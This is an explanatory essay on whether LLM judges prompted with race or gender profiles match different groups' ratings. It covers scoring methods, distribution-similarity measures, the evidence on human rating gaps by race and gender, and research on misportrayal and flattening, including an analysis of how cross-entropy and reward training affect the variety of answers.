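# Can Language Models Used as Judges Represent People of Different Races and Genders?

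## What an LLM judge does and what representing a group would require

A large language model (LLM) is a program trained on a large amount of text to predict the next word or piece of a word. Most people know LLMs as chatbots, but researchers and companies also use them as judges. An LLM judge rates or ranks content, such as a chatbot's answer, a Reddit comment, an image or a story, in place of a human rater. A rater, called an "annotator" in many papers, is a person who gives labels or scores to content. Researchers and companies usually use LLM judges because collecting ratings from people takes time and money.

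Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) used language models to compare chat assistants on open-ended questions, which have no answer key. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, they called this approach "LLM-as-a-judge" and described the model as a surrogate for humans. The judge could pick the better of two answers, score a single answer, or grade an answer against a reference solution. GPT-4's verdicts matched human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as two humans agreed with each other.

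Raters often disagree about offensiveness, safety and fair portrayal, and some of this disagreement may be related to their race and gender. An LLM judge that replaces them will probably match some people's ratings more closely than others'. Whether it can represent people of different races and genders depends first on what "represent" means, and researchers have tested at least four kinds of representation.

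### From a comment to a score

*A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Gu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) describes how an LLM judges an item with the formula E ← P(x ⊕ C). The item being judged is x, C is the context (mostly the prompt), ⊕ joins the two, P is the model's probability function, and E is the resulting evaluation. E may be a score, a label, a choice or a sentence. Developers mostly ask for a number on a scale, a yes or no, or the better of two items.

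*LLM-as-a-Demographic* (Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini, 2026) includes an offensiveness task that illustrates each step. The item is a Reddit comment whose writer mocks certain laws, hopes they fall, and wants old men in politics to stop dictating what women do with their bodies. The prompt gives the question of how offensive the comment is, then the comment, then five options from A, "not offensive at all", to E, "very offensive". It ends with an open bracket where the answer belongs, so that the natural next token (the unit of text a model predicts) is one of the five letters.

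The model then assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. Occhipinti and colleagues keep the probabilities of the five letters and rescale them to add up to 1. This discards little of the probability, since the letters account for at least 96.7% of it in every model they tested. For this comment, Llama 70B, a model from Meta that anyone can download, assigned 0.00 to A, 0.07 to B, 0.40 to C, 0.52 to D and 0.01 to E.

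A developer who wants one label takes the most probable letter, which is D. One who wants a number assigns the letters the values 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1 and averages them, weighted by probability, to get 0.62. Occhipinti and colleagues keep all five probabilities. Finally, someone compares the output with people's ratings and reports the match as a percentage of agreement, an average error or a similarity. Four men and four women in the data rated this comment, and none chose D.

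How widely a model spreads its probability over the options also depends on its training. A base model has learned only to predict text. An instruction-tuned model, such as a chatbot, has also been trained to follow instructions, which concentrates its probability on fewer options. On a measure where 0 means all probability on one option and 1 means an even spread over the five, the base models in *LLM-as-a-Demographic* average 0.919 and the instruction-tuned ones 0.274.

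### Three jobs under one name

That prompt doesn't specify who is answering. A judge given such a prompt is an unconditioned judge. It rates the item, and whoever runs it treats the rating as that of a generic rater.

A demographic profile is wording in the prompt that tells the judge to answer as a member of a group. Occhipinti and colleagues put a line such as "In terms of race or ethnicity, you are White" before the question and change nothing else, so any change in the output comes from the profile. Lutz, Sen and colleagues (2025), in *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)*, reviewed the prompts of 47 papers and found three formats: "You are a Hispanic woman", "Think of a Hispanic woman", and a mock interview in which the person states her identity. Some papers don't name the group and rely on a surname such as "Ms. Hernandez". The choice of wording affected how well the models matched the groups,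 so a result for one wording may not hold for another.

A closely related task is perspective-taking, which means estimating how a group would rate an item instead of giving one's own rating. In *From Fallback to Frontline*, Amin, Tian and colleagues (2026) asked models what percentage of women, men or non-binary people would find a comment toxic. A model could estimate these percentages well but do badly when given a profile and asked to answer as that one person.

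In other work, the group appears in the material being judged, and the judge rates how a text or image portrays it. In *Beyond Demographic Discrimination* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 labels whether another model's answer favours a privileged group, a marginalised group or neither. In *StereoTales* (2026), models and people rate how harmful the stereotyped associations in generated stories are. In *Quantifying Risk of Epistemic Harm from the Use of AI Surrogates*, Khan, Sivakumar and colleagues compared how 193 people and five models rated 50 identity groups in a study of stereotypes.

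Here it is less obvious whose ratings a judge should match. There are arguments for matching members of the portrayed group and for matching the general public, and a written labelling rule may settle some cases without either. A single human rater checked 720 verdicts for *Beyond Demographic Discrimination* and agreed with 98.8% of them. This is good evidence that the judge applied the labels as that person did, but it doesn't show whether raters of different races would have disagreed about the same answers.

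### Four things a judge could match

Suppose the job is to answer as a Black woman. What should the answer equal?

It could equal one person's label, meaning the rating that person gave to a particular item. In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) trained the base model Llama 3 8B to predict such labels, using five datasets with 21,632 texts and 2,614 raters. The comment about the laws also comes from these datasets. Adding a rater's age, gender, race and education improved predictions for raters already in the training data, but adding an arbitrary identification number improved them much more. Neither helped noticeably for raters new to the model. The gain from demographics came mainly from raters with a unique combination of traits, for whom the profile worked like an identification number. At least for this model and these tasks, a demographic profile is a poor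 predictor of an individual's ratings.

That failure need not matter if the target is a group mean, the average rating that a group's members give to an item. Amin and colleagues define it as

f*(x, g) = E[Y_h(x)],

where h is a randomly drawn member of group g, and Y_h(x) is that person's own rating of item x on a scale from 0 to 1. Nobody observes f* directly. Researchers approximate it by averaging over many raters, at least 50 from the group for each comment in the toxicity data that Amin and colleagues used. Individual quirks partly cancel in an average, so a judge can be wrong about most individuals and still land on the mean. Conversely, a judge that reproduces one woman's label may be far from the average over women.

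A label distribution is the share of a group's raters who choose each point on a rating scale. It contains more information than the group's mean rating, because different distributions can have the same mean. Kutzner, Kacperski and colleagues (2026), in *Consequential Behaviour and Representational Fairness in the Validation of Synthetic Research*, therefore test "location" (the average) and "dispersion" (the variation) separately when a model stands in for survey respondents. A model that passes only the location test supports claims about a group's average, but not about variation within the group. Some of these researchers work for a company that builds such artificial respondents, so this restriction also applies to their own business.

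Amin and colleagues agree that the full distribution is the harder target, and some researchers explicitly ask for it. In *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models* (2024), GPT-4 stated groups' opinion distributions with an average error of 0.204, compared with 0.250 for people guessing the opinions of others. According to the paper, this human baseline is easy to beat because people are bad at guessing what supporters of the opposing party think.

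Finally, a judge could match what members say about themselves in their own words. In *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten*, Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024) asked people of 16 identities open questions, such as what it is like to be a woman in America today, and compared their replies with those of four models given matching profiles. They reached more critical conclusions than earlier studies, partly, they say, because they looked at individual differences and free text, while the earlier successes involved averages and multiple choice. The models showed signs of resembling outsiders more than members on questions about identity and politics, but not on labelling tasks such as toxicity.

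So if a model matches a group's multiple-choice answers, that is weak evidence that it can match the group's explanations. Two raters can both choose C for opposite reasons, and a model could reproduce the share of women who choose each letter while giving explanations that few women would recognise. Lutz and colleagues judge survey answers and self-descriptions by opposing standards. They expect survey answers to differ between groups and want those differences to follow real differences of opinion. But in self-descriptions they treat differences by race or gender as a fault, because there is little evidence that those traits alone distinguish how people describe themselves.

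### One comment and eight raters

The numbers for the comment about the laws show how a mean differs from a distribution. In the table, the rows for people give the number of raters, and the rows for Llama 70B give probabilities.

| | A | B | C | D | E | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four men | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.375 |
| Four women | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.375 |
| Llama 70B, no profile | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.40 | 0.52 | 0.01 | 0.62 |
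| Llama 70B, man's profile | 0.12 | 0.46 | 0.28 | 0.13 | 0.01 | 0.36 |
| Llama 70B, woman's profile | 0.84 | 0.13 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.05 |

The men's mean is (0.25 + 0.25 + 0.5 + 0.5) / 4 = 0.375, and the women's is (0 + 0 + 0.5 + 1) / 4 = 0.375. A judge that returned 0.375 for both groups would match both means but be wrong about all eight people, because 0.375 is not a point on the scale. Its output also would not show that the men's ratings are close together, while two women found nothing offensive and one chose the maximum.

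To compare whole distributions, Occhipinti and colleagues use the earth mover's distance. Picture each distribution as heaps of earth on five spots in a row. The distance is the least work that turns one arrangement into the other, where work is the amount of earth times the number of steps it travels. On an ordered five-point scale this reduces to a short sum. Let P₁ be the share of ratings at A, P₂ the share at A or B, and so on up to P₄, with Q₁ to Q₄ the same for the other distribution. Then

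EMD = |P₁ − Q₁| + |P₂ − Q₂| + |P₃ − Q₃| + |P₄ − Q₄|.

The largest possible distance is 4, when everyone in one group chooses A and everyone in the other chooses E. The similarity score is s = 1 − EMD/4, which runs from 0 to 1. The method follows *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023), which compared models with survey respondents. Some other common measures ignore the order of the options, so mistaking A for B counts as much as mistaking A for E.

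The running shares are 0, 0.5, 1 and 1 for the men and 0.5, 0.5, 0.75 and 0.75 for the women. The differences are 0.5, 0, 0.25 and 0.25, which add up to a distance of 1.0, so the similarity is 1 − 1.0/4 = 0.75. The two groups have identical means, but they are as far apart as if they had started with the same ratings and every rater in one group had moved one step along the scale.

Llama 70B scores 0.91 against the four men when given a man's profile, but only 0.67 against the four women when given a woman's profile. With the woman's profile, it put only 0.03 on C, D and E together, the answers half of the women gave. The man's profile produced a closer match even to the women, scoring 0.80 against them. With no profile, the model scores 0.76 against the men and 0.64 against the women, so each profile did improve the match to its own group.

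One comment with four raters per group is too little evidence to draw conclusions about Llama 70B. If the woman who chose E had chosen A, the woman's profile would have scored 0.92. The similarity score also tends to favor spread-out predictions when the ratings are spread out, a weakness that Occhipinti and colleagues discuss. A judge that gave every option a probability of 0.2, whatever the comment, would score 0.85 against these women's ratings. As a check, the researchers also count how often a judge's most probable option is the group's most frequent one. By that measure, the woman's profile is correct here because both options are A, even though its mean is off by more than one step on the scale.

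### The question in testable form

Once the job and the target are fixed, an experiment can test whether an LLM judge represents people of different races and genders. For a given model, prompt and set of items, it checks whether the judge's output for a group matches the responses of that group's members more closely than simple alternatives do, and about as closely for one group as for another. The alternatives should include the unconditioned judge and, as the worked item suggests, a flat guess and the profile of another group. Kutzner and colleagues add that researchers should fix the acceptable error before they look at the match, and should compare it with the variation between comparable samples of people. They also ask for results by subgroup, since a good overall figure can hide poor results for some subgroups.

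Whether a judge can represent a group may depend on the judge's job. An unconditioned judge gives one output for everybody, so it cannot match all groups where they disagree. On the comment about the laws, the men's and women's distributions are 1.0 apart, so any single distribution is at least 0.5 from one of them and cannot score above 0.875 against both. A judge given profiles has no such ceiling, but a profile can move its ratings further from the group's. The answer may also depend on the target. A model that estimates Black women's average rating well may still get the spread of their ratings or their reasons wrong.

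## How much human judgements differ by race and gender

Critics of LLM judges assume that a rater's race or gender changes the rating. If it didn't, a judge that matched White men would match everyone else too, and a demographic profile would add nothing. Researchers can test this assumption with human ratings alone. Which group's ratings models match is a separate question. Three collections of ratings are especially useful because they record each rater's demographics.

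For *When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?*, Pei and Jurgens (2023) recruited 1,484 people whose sex, age and race matched the US population. Their dataset, POPQUORN, includes 1,500 Reddit comments that 262 of these people rated for offensiveness, and 3,718 work emails that another 506 rated for politeness. Both scales run from 1 to 5, and each item has seven to nine ratings on average.

DICES has fewer items but far more raters per item. *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) uses conversations in which people tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe reply. In the part of the dataset with the best balance of races, 104 US raters remained after the researchers removed 19 careless ones, and each judged all 350 conversations. Of the 104, 57 were women and 47 were men. By race, 25 were White, 23 Black, 22 Latine, 21 Asian and 13 multiracial. For each conversation, raters answered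 16 questions about possible harms, and a single "yes" counted as that rater judging the conversation unsafe.

In *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) showed 641 US raters the same 15 social media posts, chosen to cover three kinds of content. Five were anti-Black, five were in African American English (a group of dialects common among Black Americans), and five contained swearwords but did not insult any group. The raters also answered questionnaires about their beliefs, for example on free speech and racial inequality.

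### Gaps by race

The table gives the average gaps from POPQUORN and from the 15 posts, in points on a five-point scale unless it states otherwise.

| Task | Black raters compared with White raters | Women compared with men |
|---|---|---|
| Offensiveness of Reddit comments | 0.29 higher | 0.02 lower, not significant |
| Politeness of work emails | 0.13 higher | 0.04 lower |
| Offensiveness of anti-Black posts | 0.26 higher | 0.32 standard deviations higher |
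| Offensiveness of posts in African American English | no significant gap | no significant gap |
| Offensiveness of posts with swearwords | no significant gap | no significant gap |

In POPQUORN, Black raters found the same comments more offensive than White raters did, and the same emails more polite. Hispanic raters found the comments less offensive than White raters did, by 0.30 points, so non-White raters did not all differ from White raters in the same direction. These results come from a regression that compares people's ratings of the same item while holding gender, age and education constant.

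That regression probably makes the gaps look more certain than they are. Pei and Jurgens allowed for differences between comments but not between individual raters, and each person rated 50 items. One unusually severe Black rater therefore adds 50 high ratings, which the regression treats as 50 separate pieces of evidence about Black raters. Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026), in *Who and What?*, reanalysed the offensiveness ratings with a separate baseline for every rater. They found no overall difference by race, gender or any other recorded trait that was clearly distinguishable from zero, either in these ratings or in a second dataset on hate speech. Their method pushes small, uncertain effects towards zero, so the result doesn't prove that the groups rate alike. But a representative sample of 262 people contains only a few dozen Black raters, which is too few to estimate a gap of a third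 of a point precisely.

Pei and Jurgens also compared their raters' averages with the comments' scores from an earlier dataset. The correlation was 0.66 for White raters and about 0.4 for Black and Asian raters. Pei and Jurgens suggest that this is because mostly White people produced the earlier scores. That may be right, but a representative US sample also contains many more White raters than Black or Asian ones. Averaging over more people reduces noise, which would by itself raise the correlation.

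The gap on anti-Black posts is better supported. Sap and colleagues averaged each rater's scores for the five posts, so every person counted once. Both groups found the posts offensive, but Black raters gave a higher average score (3.85) than White raters (3.59), a difference of 0.30 standard deviations. The result might not hold for other posts, since it comes from only five. In a follow-up with 571 posts and 173 raters, race did not significantly affect ratings of anti-Black posts, but beliefs about racism did. Only about 35 of those raters were Black, so the follow-up could easily have missed a gap of the same size.

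*Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues, 2023) found no clear difference in chatbot safety ratings between the main racial groups after holding the other traits constant. It analysed 101,286 ratings from all of DICES, including its raters in India, with a separate baseline for every rater and every conversation.

### Gaps by gender

Differences between men and women are mostly smaller than those between racial groups. In POPQUORN, men and women show no detectable difference in their ratings of offensiveness. Their ratings of how polite emails are differ by 0.04 points, about a seventh of the gap between raters aged 50 to 54 and those aged 18 to 25. In DICES, Homan and colleagues estimate an 89% probability that men and women differ at all, but only a 38% probability that the difference is large.

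The rater's gender may matter little even when judging sexism. In *Assessing the Reliability of LLMs Annotations in the Context of Demographic Bias* (2025), women were slightly more likely than men to label a tweet sexist, but the difference was not significant. The clearest gender gap in these studies is on anti-Black posts, which women rated 0.32 standard deviations more offensive than men did. This gap is as large as the one between Black and White raters of the same posts.

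An average over all women can hide groups of women who differ in opposite directions. According to Homan and colleagues, East Asian women were 53.5% less likely than White men to rate a conversation unsafe, while South Asian women were more likely than White raters of either gender to see a problem. In *GRASP*, Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues (2023) also found that combinations of race and gender separated the DICES raters better than either trait alone. White men stood out, choosing "safe" nearly three times as often as "unsafe". But the 104 raters included only nine White men and nine Asian women. Two or three unusual people could produce much of this pattern, so I would not build a judge's demographic profile on it.

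### What a group label reveals about one rater

Raters' beliefs about race predicted their scores for anti-Black posts much better than their own race did. If the scores in both groups follow bell curves of equal width, the gap of 0.30 standard deviations means that a randomly chosen Black rater gives a higher score than a randomly chosen White rater about 58% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no gap. Race accounts for roughly 1% of the variation in raters' scores in that sample. The questionnaire on racist beliefs had a correlation of −0.51 with the same scores, which corresponds to 26% of the variation.

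Agreement between raters in the DICES data shows the same thing. Prabhakaran and colleagues measured how well members of a group agreed with each other and with everyone else, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. If race strongly shaped ratings, people should agree much more within their group than outside it. Black raters scored 0.193 among themselves and 0.181 with others. Women scored 0.160 among themselves and 0.175 with others, so they agreed slightly less with other women than with men. Asian women scored 0.073 among themselves and 0.134 with everyone else, so a language model told to judge these conversations as an Asian woman would have little shared view to reproduce.

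Orlikowski and colleagues tested how much demographics help to predict raters' ratings. Their five datasets cover intimacy, offensiveness, politeness, safety and sentiment, and include POPQUORN and DICES. They chose tasks on which earlier work had reported demographic effects, so the test should have favoured demographics. They compared versions of one model that received the text alone or the text with the rater's demographics, the rater's ID number, or both. The score weighted every point on the scale equally, so a model couldn't do well by always predicting the most common rating.

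The identification number helped much more than demographics with familiar raters, and neither helped noticeably with new ones, even though the model could have seen the same texts in training with other people's ratings. For familiar raters, adding demographics to the number improved the results very little, if at all. For those with the most common combinations of traits, demographics didn't consistently improve the results even without the number.

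This implies that people of the same age, gender, race and education still rate quite differently. A few dozen of a person's earlier ratings reveal habits that their demographic profile does not. The models given raters' identification numbers also came closer to the real distribution of labels on texts that divided the raters.

The failure with new raters could be partly due to the model. Orlikowski and colleagues mostly used one small model, with 8 billion parameters, although a few runs with another small model gave similar results. They think it is more likely that demographics have little effect on ratings. They cite an earlier analysis in which rater characteristics explained less than 10% of the variation in every dataset examined. In the study of sexist tweets, differences between the tweets explained 92% of the variation, which leaves 8% for the raters' traits and everything else.

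Homan and colleagues report a higher figure for DICES, about 28%, but it combines race, gender, age, education and the phase of data collection. The phases used different conversations and had different mixes of countries, and phase was associated with the largest differences in ratings, so the share due to race and gender must be well below 28%.

### How a small gap can change the majority label

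Such weak effects can't always be ignored, because a small shift can move the share of a group choosing a label across 50% and change the group's majority label. In the example below, which uses invented numbers, two groups of 100 people label two chatbot replies as safe or unsafe.

| | Group 1: unsafe | Group 2: unsafe | Majority in group 1 | Majority in group 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contested reply | 54 | 46 | unsafe | safe |
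| Clear reply | 94 | 86 | unsafe | unsafe |

The gap between the groups is 8 percentage points for both replies, but their majorities give opposite labels only for the contested one. Even there, group membership accounts for little of the variation in labels. If "unsafe" counts as 1 and "safe" as 0, the mean over all 200 people is 0.5 and the variance is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Each group's mean is 0.04 from the overall mean, so the variance between the groups is 0.04² = 0.0016. That is 0.6% of the total, and the other 99.4% is variance within the groups. Two people from the same group disagree 49.7% of the time, and two people from different groups disagree 50.3% of the time. Someone who guesses a person's label from their group is right 54% of the time, compared with 50% for a random guess.

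The size of the panel also matters, because a small difference between groups determines the label only when many people's judgements are averaged. If five raters are drawn at random from a large population that splits like group 1 and decide by majority, they label the contested reply unsafe about 57% of the time. For a population that splits like group 2, the figure is about 43%. With 101 raters the figures are 79% and 21%, and with 1,001 they are above 99% and below 1%. Most datasets have only a few raters per item, so the label on a contested item often depends on chance, whatever the raters' race or gender.

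DICES contains a real item with a much larger gap. In one conversation, the user suggests looking for "the lynching tree" and the chatbot replies with cheerful encouragement. Sixteen of the 23 Black raters (70%) called the conversation unsafe, compared with nine of the 25 White raters (36%). Women and men were much closer, at 61% and 55%. A later paper, *Intersectionality in AI Safety* (Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues, 2024), points out that the "correct" label could therefore depend on the racial mix of the raters.

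Even for this conversation, the gap between Black and White raters accounts for only about 11% of the variation among those 48 people. The conversation was also chosen from a large set as an illustration, and chance alone would produce a gap this wide on a few of every hundred contested items. Still, the history of lynching is a good reason to expect a real difference in this case.

Averages over many items can hide differences between groups. If women rate one comment as more toxic than men do, but another as less toxic, the two gaps can cancel out. Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos (2026), in *Are we chasing ghosts?*, therefore looked at individual comments whose ratings had two separate peaks. In four datasets, including DICES and ratings from Sap and colleagues, splitting the raters by race or gender consistently brought the ratings within each group closer to a single peak than random splits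 of the same size did.

I take this as the best evidence that the null results for overall averages don't settle whether judgements differ by race and gender. It shows that the pattern exists but not that it is large. In the datasets with only five or six raters per comment, raters also stayed divided on some comments however the researchers grouped them. The researchers estimate that reliable results require up to 20 raters per comment, which few datasets have.

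### Tasks where a rater's identity matters

Among the tasks studied so far, the evidence that race affects judgements is strongest for content that attacks Black people or refers to violence against them. Gender can affect judgements of the same content. *Whose View of Safety?* also reports significant differences between demographic groups in how harmful they found AI-generated images, and the differences depended on the context. Developers should collect enough ratings of such material from the affected groups to see how each group splits on contested items, rather than keep only a majority label.

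Race and gender matter much less when people rate the politeness of work emails or judge swearing that insults nobody in particular. A judge that matched White raters' average politeness score exactly would differ from Black raters' average by about 0.13 points out of 5. That difference is unlikely to change many decisions unless the developer applies a strict cut-off to a very large number of emails.

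However, the topic of an item does not reliably predict whether groups will disagree about it. Sap and colleagues found no significant gap between Black and White raters on posts in African American English, although they had expected one, but in the follow-up with 571 posts, conservative raters found such posts more offensive. The raters' gender made no significant difference to the labels for sexist tweets. Developers therefore have to test the actual items with human raters.

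The purpose of the ratings matters as much as the task. A consistent gap of a quarter of a point is large enough to matter when estimating a group's mean rating, and reweighting a sample of raters can correct an unrepresentative racial mix. But knowing a particular Black woman's race and gender helps little in predicting how she will rate a comment, and some of her earlier ratings would be far more useful.

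## Misportrayal, flattening and essentialising

Critics of LLM judges argue that a model told to answer as a member of a group gives an outsider's picture of the group (misportrayal), portrays its members as too similar (flattening), and treats their identity as the explanation for whatever they say (essentialising). The best-known evidence comes from a 2025 study by Wang and colleagues in Nature Machine Intelligence. They ran their models in July and August 2023, so their results come from systems that are now more than three years old. Newer studies have tested flattening and essentialising on later models, with partly different results.

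### Sixteen identities and nine questions

Wang and colleagues recruited 3,200 people in the United States through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. They chose 16 identities:

- by race: Black, White and Asian people
- by gender: women, men and non-binary people
- by race and gender together: Black women, Black men, White women and White men
- by age: Baby Boomers, Millennials and Generation Z
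- by disability: people with ADD or ADHD, people with impaired vision, and people without disabilities

For each identity, 100 members answered for themselves and 100 non-members answered as they imagined a member would. Each model also gave 100 answers per identity, in response to instructions such as "Speak from the perspective of a Black woman living in America". The models were OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, Meta's Llama 2 Chat, and Wizard Vicuna Uncensored, an open model trained on data without refusals and moralising.

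Both the people and the models answered in free text. To make the answers easier to compare, people also placed their own on a five-point scale, and GPT-3.5 placed the models' answers on the same scale. Before comparing texts, the researchers deleted phrases such as "as a woman", since these labels alone would have separated the groups.

They distinguish four reasons why someone might give a model a demographic profile, and they wrote or selected questions for each.

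| Reason | When it applies | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| Contingent | Only members can answer from experience | What it is like to be, for example, a woman in American society today |
| Relevant | Identity influences the answer | Two political topics, such as immigration and gun regulation |
| Subjective | The task is labelling or rewriting text, and identity might affect the result | Whether posts are toxic (race only); rewriting gloomy posts positively (gender only) |
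| Coverage | The user wants a wide range of answers | Three invented scenarios, such as an app for renting other people's personalities |

For each set of identities, Wang and colleagues chose the two political topics out of seven on which answers in a national survey depended most on identity. This is reasonable for testing whether models can reproduce group differences, but it makes the results a poor guide to topics on which groups hardly differ.

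### Members' answers and outsiders' imitations

Language models may misportray groups because of their training data. Online text rarely records its author's race or gender, and when a phrase like "a blind person" does appear, the author may well be sighted. A model therefore learns which words go with "blind person" partly from people who aren't blind, and a profile containing that phrase may lead the model to draw on what they wrote.

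To test this, Wang and colleagues used Sentence-BERT, a program that turns each text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings are close together. For each of a model's 100 answers, they found the closest of the 100 members' answers and the closest of the 100 outsiders' imitations. If the average distance is, for example, 0.26 to the closest member's answer and 0.20 to the closest outsider's imitation, the model sounds more like the outsiders. They used a significance test to check whether chance could easily produce a difference of that size.

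They repeated the comparison with five other measures. One averages the distance to all the answers instead of using only the closest one, two count shared words and word pairs, and two use the five-point scale. With six measures and four models, there are 24 comparisons for the contingent question and 48 for the two political ones. The table shows in how many of them the model was significantly closer to outsiders.

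| Persona | Contingent question (of 24) | Political questions (of 48) |
|---|---|---|
| White person | 23 | 15 |
| Person with impaired vision | 18 | 27 |
| Non-binary person | 16 | 32 |
| Generation Z | no majority | 27 |
| Woman | no majority | 26 |

One answer from GPT-4 illustrates misportrayal. Asked about immigration as a person with impaired vision, it said it could not fully see images of crowds at the border. Impaired vision has little to do with most people's views on immigration, but the label was in the prompt and the answer focused on it.

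These counts are weaker evidence than they look. All six measures use the same answers, so the 23 results out of 24 are not independent, and the contingent column uses only one question. Some participants also probably used a chatbot to write their answers. One of the researchers read eight sets of 100 answers and estimated that eight of the men imitating women had done so, but none of the women. For non-binary people, the estimates were six outsiders and two members. The researchers kept these answers in the data. A few chatbot-written imitations could be the closest match for a large share of a model's answers, making the model look more like outsiders than it is. This could have inflated the results for women and non-binary people, at least on the measures that use the closest answer.

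For race, the strongest case on the contingent question is the White persona, which isn't the one critics of LLM judges usually have in mind. Black and Asian personas are not among the strong cases on either kind of question. The test could probably have detected a difference for Black personas, since members' and outsiders' answers differed more clearly for Black people and Black women than for many other identities. Wang and colleagues suggest that White people seldom mention their own race, which leaves the subject to others, and that outsiders often discuss non-binary people and people with impaired vision. Both explanations are plausible, but the researchers offered them after seeing the results, and nobody counted how much of the relevant training text each group had written.

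A second experiment tests the mechanism more directly. Names often appear next to what their owners wrote, so a name should make a model draw on group members' own words more often than a label does. Wang and colleagues replaced "a Black man" with Darnell Pierre or DeShawn Washington, and "a Black woman" with Ebony Washington or Imani Pierre. This usually brought the answers closer to those of Black participants, though a gap remained. Llama 2 was an exception for Black men. Names such as Emily Miller and Jake Cook helped White personas less. If missing authorship were the whole explanation, names should have helped there too, since the White persona was the worst case on the contingent question. Perhaps "Emily Miller" signals race only weakly. The name prompt also used different wording ("Speak exactly like you are..."), so the name may not account for all the improvement.

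### Too little variety within a group

A model could sound like a group's members and still give only one kind of member's answer. Wang and colleagues therefore measured how much the 100 answers for each identity differed. They used four measures: the share of words and word pairs found in hardly any other answer, the average distance in meaning between two answers, the total variance in meaning, and how many points on the five-point scale the answers used.

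All four models gave less varied answers than people did, on every question and by nearly every measure. When the question was what it is like to be non-binary, the models' answers often described other people ignoring their pronouns. Non-binary participants also described this, but one used both "he" and "they", and another described disputes over who counts as non-binary.

GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 typically covered only three of the five points on the scale, though that count may be too low. People rated their own answers, but GPT-3.5 assigned the models' ratings after seeing one example each of a 1, a 3 and a 5, which may have steered it away from 2 and 4. The measures based on the text don't have this problem, and they also show flattening.

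A user might try to restore variety by raising the temperature, which makes a model choose less likely words more often. At temperature T, the software raises every probability to the power 1/T and rescales them to sum to 1. Wang and colleagues tried 1.0, 1.2 and 1.4 with GPT-4. At 1.4 the text became nonsense, and only the measure of unusual words reached the human level, because nonsense contains many of them.

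Raising the temperature is too blunt a way to reproduce the spread of human opinion. Suppose a model gives two answers probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01, while people split 70 to 30. A temperature of 1.4 changes the model's probabilities only to about 0.96 and 0.04. Reaching 0.70 and 0.30 would take a temperature of about 5.4. In free text, the same temperature applies to every word, including the many places where only one or two words make sense, so the text becomes incoherent long before the opinions vary as much as people's do.

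Later work has found the same lack of variety with other models and tasks. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) lists six comparisons in which models' answers varied less than people's. *Distribution-First Population Simulation* (2026) cites a large study in which simulated "twins" of real people varied less than the people themselves on 154 of 164 outcomes. So flattening is much better established than misportrayal, although its size depends on the model and on how researchers ask for the answers.

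### Does the loss function cause flattening?

Wang and colleagues predict that newer models will not easily overcome flattening, because they trace it to how models learn. Training adjusts a model to lower a loss function, usually cross-entropy, which measures the error in its predictions. They argue that cross-entropy rewards a model for producing more likely text and so discourages a wide range of answers.

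That is a mistake about cross-entropy. Suppose 70% of a group's members give one answer to a question and 30% give another, and a model assigns the first answer a probability of q. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to whichever answer occurred, so its average is

L(q) = −0.7 ln q − 0.3 ln(1 − q).

| Model's probabilities | Average loss (nats) |
|---|---|
| 0.50 and 0.50 | 0.69 |
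| 0.70 and 0.30 | 0.61 |
| 0.90 and 0.10 | 0.76 |
| 0.99 and 0.01 | 1.39 |

The loss, measured in nats (the unit that results from using natural logarithms), is lowest when q is exactly 0.7. A model that puts nearly all its probability on the majority's answer has more than twice that loss, because 30% of the time it gave the true answer a very low probability. Even a model that splits its probability evenly does better. For any number of answers, the average loss equals a fixed amount, set by how varied the true answers are, plus a penalty that is zero only if the model matches the true distribution.

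The argument would hold if language models learned from text by maximising accuracy, but they don't. Flattening does improve accuracy. If 70% of a group gives one answer and 30% gives another, a model that always gives the majority's answer is correct 70% of the time, while one that answers in the true proportions is correct only 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of the time.

Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, turned this point into a theorem and tested it. They measured variety by the chance that two independent answers to the same question are identical. In the example, that chance is 0.58 for the group and 0.99² + 0.01² = 0.98 for the model that nearly always sides with the majority. They proved that the difference between the two chances is at most the square root of the model's excess loss. Here the excess loss is 1.39 − 0.61 = 0.78,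 so the difference could be as large as 0.88, but it is only 0.40. The bound is loose, but it shrinks to zero as the loss approaches its minimum, so a model that has nearly minimised cross-entropy on a group's answers cannot be much less varied than the group.

They then trained four small instruction-tuned models further on answers from three large surveys, using ordinary cross-entropy loss. Before this training, for three of the four models, two answers from the same model were typically 1.6 to 2.9 times as likely to match as answers from two people. With enough survey data, the ratio came close to 1 for all four models on all three surveys. If the loss function caused flattening, more training with the same loss should not have removed the flattening.

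The original argument is still partly right, because training with cross-entropy moves a model towards the distribution of its training text, which may differ from the distribution of opinion within a group. If most online text about non-binary people discusses pronouns, a model that matches this text perfectly will talk about pronouns too often. But in that case the flatness comes from the text, and training on different text could change it.

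### What later training does to variety

Developers usually train a base model further on example answers, which is called supervised fine-tuning, and then reward it for answers that people or other models prefer. The reward stage has a different objective. With the usual penalty for straying from the earlier model, the ideal result is

new probability ∝ old probability × exp(reward / β),

where β sets how strong the penalty is. Suppose a model has learned the 70/30 split correctly, and the majority's answer earns a reward that is higher by 2β. The odds of that answer rise from 7:3 to about 17:1, so it now has a probability of about 0.95. Unlike cross-entropy, this objective can call for flattening even when training works perfectly.

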